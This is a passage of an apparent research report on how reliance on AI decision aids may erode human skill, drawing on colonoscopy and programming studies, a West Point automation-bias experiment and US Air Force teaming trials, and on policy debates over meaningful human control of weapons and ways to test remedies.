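The best-known measurement of experts' unaided performance after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the live picture, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction.

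Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant when the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was not significantly different from their rate before it arrived.

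However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors or different patients might account for some of the fall. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which would be expected if those high rates were partly luck. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell, but the change was not statistically significant.

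If the AI did cause the decline, skill atrophy is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still performed almost half of their procedures without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which is closer to complacency carried over into unaided work.

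A later Norwegian trial is consistent with this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, this final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate.

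Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it enough to be affected. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest change.

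An analyst who searches drone video for vehicles does similar work to the Polish doctors who searched for polyps, since both look for small objects in a moving picture while software marks candidates. The Polish result suggests that such an analyst might perform worse than usual when the software fails. It cannot show the effect of years of daily use, because analysts who always had the software would get far less unaided practice than the doctors did. The tasks also differ because an enemy hides its vehicles and sets out decoys.

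### Programmers who learn with AI

Newcomers face a different risk from veterans. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined that risk. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and to instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that required diagnosing errors in code.

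That weakness matters to the military because an officer who checks a machine-written plan is also looking for errors in work they did not produce. The engineers in the trial were in a similar position to a lieutenant who drafts a first intelligence estimate with an AI tool and submits a good one without learning how to write it. But the engineers had one session and took a quiz straight afterwards, while an officer has months or years to learn, often with an instructor. The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how large a lasting difference would be.

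How people use AI also seems to affect what they learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then could ask for simulated AI help, then worked without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase, although weaker participants may have been more likely to ask. When help cost less, people asked for it more often.

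*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement. This association did not appear among users on the rosters of two major international contests. Qualifying for contests held without AI may select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Military examinations without AI might sort trainees similarly, though the study found only an association, and users of the site don't have to pass a contest to keep using it.

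Lenharo also reports a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an older, non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case is much closer than either colonoscopy study to skill atrophy, and to what a military staff might experience if it lost its network after years of automated planning.

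### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues say there is limited behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. They recruited the cadets by emailing 529 of them on a compulsory course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from an earlier survey in nine countries, and the researchers kept only those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

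Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

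To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The trial totals include those in which the advice was correct. Considering only wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. Across all advisers, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested one and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

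Cadets and civilians showed nearly the same algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. The researchers concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The rejection figures, however, are weak evidence that either group disliked algorithms. About half of the 516 cadet trials, roughly 258, should have included correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. Cadets guessing at random would have disagreed with correct advice only about 129 times, so the count seems to include many cases in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

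Skill at the task does not seem to explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, but practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers took group membership into account. Knowledge of AI did not predict it either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may be responsible, but they did not test this. The groups also differed in other ways, including when they took the survey. The civilians took it in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The researchers consider the comparison valid because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

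The experiment measured reliance at one moment. The cadets had not spent months with the aid, and it was wrong about half the time, so they had little chance to come to trust it. Operators in the field are more likely to work with an aid that is nearly always right, and participants in the experiments of the 1990s stopped watching closely when a machine behaved steadily. The experiment also could not detect cases in which a person misses something because the system gave no warning. The result is encouraging about how future officers treat advice from an unfamiliar machine, but it is not evidence about their skills after a tour of duty working with one.

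### The case for teaming

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), James Ryseff of the research institute RAND argues that people and machines can achieve more together than either can alone. Machines can search huge amounts of data without tiring, while people are better placed to understand why an enemy battalion is where it is. Ryseff also warns that badly designed teams do worse than the AI alone, which could tempt commanders to remove the people.

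Ryseff doubts that AI explanations will help. Studies have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. People who can judge the AI's answer themselves don't need an explanation, and the rest learn from it only that the AI seems to have worked hard. Ryseff would rather troops worked with AI in realistic exercises until they know its strengths and weaknesses. He also wants developers to build aids for tasks people do badly, such as one that finds only the hidden bombs soldiers would miss. Soldiers would still have to find the easier bombs themselves, which would give them regular practice. Ryseff's case for teaming people with AI therefore depends on people keeping their own expertise, but he gives no measurements of whether they do.

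The US Air Force has tested how crews work with AI in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in 2025, AI tools helped battle managers identify possible actions against a threat, and average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Aerospace America. In the second, crews matched weapons to targets with and without AI. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with similar accuracy.

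In the third experiment, crews spent about 19 minutes devising courses of action, such as a route and supporting aircraft for a bomber, and 48% of their options were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tools took less than a minute and that 97% of their options were viable. These figures compare the best tools with typical human performance. Richards and Arrington add that the 97% came from one company, which had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and that the event lasted only two weeks. One operator called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" that people still had to finish.

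Losing the skill of planning by hand may matter less if crews working that way produce viable plans less than half the time, but only while the tools are available and their data are in order. People also need skill to finish an 80% solution or to spot a plan that won't work, and they may get less practice at this as the machine's share of the work grows. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that in the more automated arrangement the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations, and people "just make some final decisions".

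The Air Force watched crews work without AI before it introduced the tools, and its human-performance researchers collected data on the operators' performance and workload. This gives it part of what a before-and-after study of skill would need. Neither Henley's account nor the U.S. Department of War's mentions a later test of the same crews without the tools, and two weeks would in any case be too short to show skill atrophy.

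## Human control of weapons when operators lack the skill to intervene, 2015 to 2026

An officer who approves a plan that a computer has drafted and ranked is formally in charge of it. Since the 2010s, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over what else the officer needs for that control to be meaningful. Most of their answers include training, but far fewer address what happens if the officer's skills fade after training.

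### The elements of meaningful human control

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for CNAS, examined what advocates of the concept were saying and how armed forces already used weapons with some autonomy. They identified three essential components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
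3. Designers and testers have made effective control of the weapon possible, and operators have had the training to exercise it.

Only the training requirement mentions skill, but the others mostly depend on it. An operator can deliberately approve a classification without understanding how the system reached it, which makes the decision conscious but not informed. Information helps only people who can interpret it, and the crew of the Vincennes had correct altitude data but misreported it. Design and testing depend less on the operator, although a test with expert crews shows little about how well ordinary crews would control the weapon.

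The three components do not specify how much skill is enough or how long it has to last. An operator who passed a course two years ago and has since only watched the system work may still count as trained. CNAS (2015) told delegates at UN talks in April that proper training helps keep weapons controllable, but took no position on whether states should adopt meaningful human control as a standard.

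A Just Security summary of the research listed three concerns behind the concept: that nobody would be accountable for what autonomous weapons did, that people would offload moral responsibility for killing, and that the weapons would be out of control on the battlefield. All three can arise even with a person at the console if that person cannot tell good output from bad. It would be hard, for example, to blame a novice for approving a recommendation that only an expert would have questioned.

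### What the rules require of operators

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires the Pentagon to establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, operators and commanders must be able to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators".

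"Human judgment" has a broad meaning here. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and within the law. The standard does not require manual control or a human in the loop, so the weapon can then operate autonomously. An operator could presumably meet this standard without being able to identify a target unaided. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out much of the AI planning software that staffs now use, even when its output influences where weapons strike.

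The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the procedures under it. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defense bill for 2027 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could not remove a statutory requirement by revising its directive.

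The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. It applies to all military AI, including software that only generates recommendations, but has no legal force. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

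American support for such efforts has since weakened. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed the final document of a separate summit on military AI in Spain, compared with about 60 at each of the two previous summits (Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*). The 35 were about a third of the countries attending and did not include the United States or China (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The United States used to lead the work of helping other countries under the declaration, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the summits could take over some of it.

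A binding international rule could come from the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by campaigners who follow the talks, describes a discussion of the draft text in early 2026 in which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the rival phrase in the negotiations.

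On 4 September 2026, the group of government experts running the talks adopted its report by consensus. According to a UN transcript, the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether there would be a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128 and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

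The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a treaty, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should include (ICRC, 2026). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. The convention's review conference that month agreed only to more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, and states did not settle whether future measures would be binding.

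As of December 2026, the convention contains no binding rule on how skilled the operators of autonomous weapons must be. The American directive and the Political Declaration both emphasise understanding the system, which is only part of what an operator needs to intervene. An operator may know that an aid is wrong one time in 100 but be unable to recognise that case, or to do the task when the aid is down.

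### When skill loss matters most: a worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a unit has to identify 10,000 possible targets, and its decision aid is unavailable for 10% of them. When the aid is working, it is wrong in 1% of cases, and a skilled operator catches 80% of those errors. Without the aid, the same operator is wrong in 5% of cases. Once the operator's skill has faded, they catch only 20% of the aid's errors and are wrong in 15% of unaided cases.

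| Errors per 10,000 identifications | Skilled operator | Operator whose skill has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Aid working (9,000 cases) | 18 | 72 |
| Aid unavailable (1,000 cases) | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 68 (0.68%) | 222 (2.22%) |

The total error rate combines the aid's errors that the operator misses with the errors the operator makes without the aid. The operator has the aid in 90% of cases, and it errs in 1% of those. A skilled operator misses 20% of the aid's errors and errs in 5% of cases without it, for a total of 0.9 × 1% × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%. An operator whose skill has faded misses 80% of the aid's errors and errs in 15% of cases without it, for a total of 0.9 × 1% × 80% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.22%.

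Errors have more than tripled, but the unit still makes fewer than half the 500 that a skilled operator would have made by hand before the unit had the aid. A commander who looked only at the total could reasonably conclude that the aid was a success and that refresher training could wait.

Skill loss raises the operator's error rate from 5% to 15% when the aid is down, but adds only 0.6 percentage points while the aid works. If outages affected about 30% of cases, the unit would do no better than one that had kept its skills and never had an aid.

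The example is simplified in several ways that favour the aid. It gives every error the same weight, but an enemy has most reason to jam a network during an attack, when mistakes are likely to do the most harm. If each decision during an outage mattered four times as much as a routine one, the operator with faded skills would do more harm overall than a skilled operator working by hand. The example also ignores deception. Decoys that raised the aid's error rate from 1% to about 5% would eliminate its advantage over skilled manual work, even if the operator still caught a fifth of its errors.

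The arithmetic also treats errors as independent, so that the operator is as likely to catch one as another. But a poor picture may mislead both the aid and the person checking it, and a single software fault can produce many wrong answers in a row. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the operator always knows when the aid is unavailable, but an operator who does not know that a system is faulty, like the sailors on the Gettysburg, may not switch to manual methods.

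### Who is in control?

Some critics argue that a person who cannot judge a system's output gives only formal approval. Hawley's work supports this view, since he concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) likewise discusses training and design as part of the quality of human involvement, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

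It is harder to decide how little skill makes approval merely formal. In the example, the operator whose skill has faded still catches one error in five, and may also have information the aid lacks, such as a change in a friendly patrol's route. Control is a matter of degree, and the concept does not specify whether catching 20% of errors is enough. A minimum test would be whether the operator's decisions are better than approving everything automatically. An operator who fails this test adds delay without improving the decisions.

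Others place control mainly with commanders and designers. The Pentagon's standard leans this way, since it can be met when a person assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by the philosopher Kate Devitt, proposes a version of this idea called "advance control directives". Commanders would authorise a system's future actions under set conditions, much as patients write down in advance what treatment they would accept. This suits engagements too fast for anyone to supervise, such as a mass missile attack. It also directs attention to the people who made the most important decisions in the Patriot case, years before anyone fired.

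However, this approach moves the need for skill to other people. A commander has to foresee how the weapon will behave in conditions that may change after launch, which takes experience. If small staffs with AI tools replace the large ones in which officers used to learn targeting, future commanders may lack that experience too. Advance directives also cannot cover a situation that nobody foresaw, the same weakness Bainbridge found in written procedures.

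A more optimistic argument is that delegation improves human judgement, because officers have more time to consider whether an attack is wise, lawful or necessary when software searches the imagery and drafts the orders. This is plausible for staffs that spend most of their day compiling information, but it depends on how they use the time they save. The airline pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues let their minds wander more when the autopilot was flying, and a headquarters under pressure may use the time to process more targets. The argument would be stronger with evidence that officers who use AI tools deliberate longer or reject more bad plans.

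The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that soldiers may also lose moral skill. *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) draws on the idea in virtue ethics that people acquire qualities such as courage, integrity and compassion through repeated practice. Soldiers need to practise analysing moral problems, deliberating and acting, especially in the use of force. If machines take over the tasks that provide this practice, the skills and the virtues that depend on them may decline. Vallor called this "moral deskilling" and considered it a serious risk even if a person supervises the machine and can step in.

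Vallor thought the consequences could be grave, because ideals of military virtue help to distinguish legitimate force from criminal or mercenary violence and motivate restraint in war. Her argument is philosophical, and she did not measure moral skill before and after automation. Combat can also harden people instead of making them wiser, so operators who make fewer decisions about killing would not necessarily make worse ones. But if Vallor is right, technical refresher training would not be enough, because an operator might correctly identify a military truck but have had no practice in judging whether it is worth attacking beside a crowded market.

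### Remedies and how to test them

A unit could measure both abilities in the worked example. It could plant known errors in the aid's output during an exercise and count how many the operators catch, then switch the aid off and count the operators' own errors. The planted errors would have to be rare, perhaps 20 in 2,000 recommendations, because operators who often see the aid fail are likely to watch it more closely than they would in service. A small crew might need several exercises to produce a reliable result.

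#### Deciding what soldiers must do unaided

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Reid (2026) proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share between soldiers and machines, and which skills soldiers must keep without machine help. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers accordingly. Reid supports the use of AI, citing the advantages shown by the 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven, but wants soldiers to understand the tasks, assumptions and decisions that AI is taking over.

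Research on skill decay supports the general idea, because people keep skills by practising them and no unit has time to practise everything. But Reid offers no trial showing that units with such a line perform better. The middle category, teaming, could also require a lot of training. Reid wants human judgement to safeguard against flawed AI output, and a soldier who has to catch flaws may need nearly as much knowledge as one who does the whole task. If commanders treated teaming as a reason to cut training, the line would speed up the skill loss it was meant to prevent.

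The worked example suggests that soldiers most need unaided skill for tasks where outages are likely and errors could do serious harm, and need it less for tasks that can wait until the system is back. To test a proposed division of tasks between soldiers and machines, one unit could practise the soldiers' tasks without the aid while a similar unit kept its usual schedule. Both would then take unannounced tests without the aid after six and twelve months. The tests should include some tasks assigned to machines, to check whether the first unit had given up a skill it needed.

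#### Practising with and without the aid

The best experimental support for Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, who found that a brief return to manual work improved later monitoring. No comparable study has followed a military crew over several years.

Practice takes time, and during real operations it also means accepting more errors. Suppose the skilled operator in the example stayed skilled by doing one in ten cases by hand while the aid was working. The total error rate would be 1.11%, half the 2.22% expected if the operator's skill faded, but higher than the 0.68% expected if the operator could stay skilled without practice. Weapon crews could avoid the extra errors by practising in simulators.

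A unit could randomly assign crews to practise either only with the aid or both with and without it, keeping total training time the same. If the crews that practised both ways did better in outages but worse with the aid, commanders would have to decide how much routine performance to give up for better performance in outages. Crews should also practise switching to unaided work, since an aid may fail halfway through an engagement.

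#### Teaching AI literacy

Teaching AI literacy is the remedy closest to the Political Declaration's training requirement, and a short course is relatively cheap. However, there is only weak evidence that general knowledge of AI protects people from bad advice. In the West Point experiment, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Soldiers may learn that AI systems make mistakes and still be unable to recognise a mistake in a radar track.

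Teaching crews how their own system fails is more promising. The Army neglected to do this with Patriot before 2003. Researchers could test this training by briefing half the crews on an aid's known faults, then planting both those faults and unfamiliar ones. If the briefed crews caught only the faults they had heard about, the course would have taught them to recognise those faults without improving their judgement. Instructors would also have to update the course with each new version of the software.

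#### A duty to challenge recommendations

Armed forces could formally require a named person to question the system's recommendation and the commander's decision before anyone fires. The lack of forceful backup on the Gettysburg suggests why this might help, but it does not show that a formal requirement reduces errors. Junior sailors may still hesitate to contradict a captain, and people without the necessary skill may question decisions without catching errors.

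Challenges also take time, and some will be wrong. The worked example assumed that operators never reject correct advice. If the skilled operator overruled 1% of the aid's correct recommendations, the error rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points, more than doubling. A duty to challenge should therefore usually require the challenger to give a reason and check other evidence before anyone overrules the aid.

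In a trial, crews could run the same scenarios with and without a designated challenger. The unit would record how many planted errors each crew caught, how many correct recommendations it rejected and how long each decision took. Some scenarios should allow less than a minute for a decision, as in the Tornado shootdown, because a challenge that helps a planning staff may come too late for an air-defense crew.
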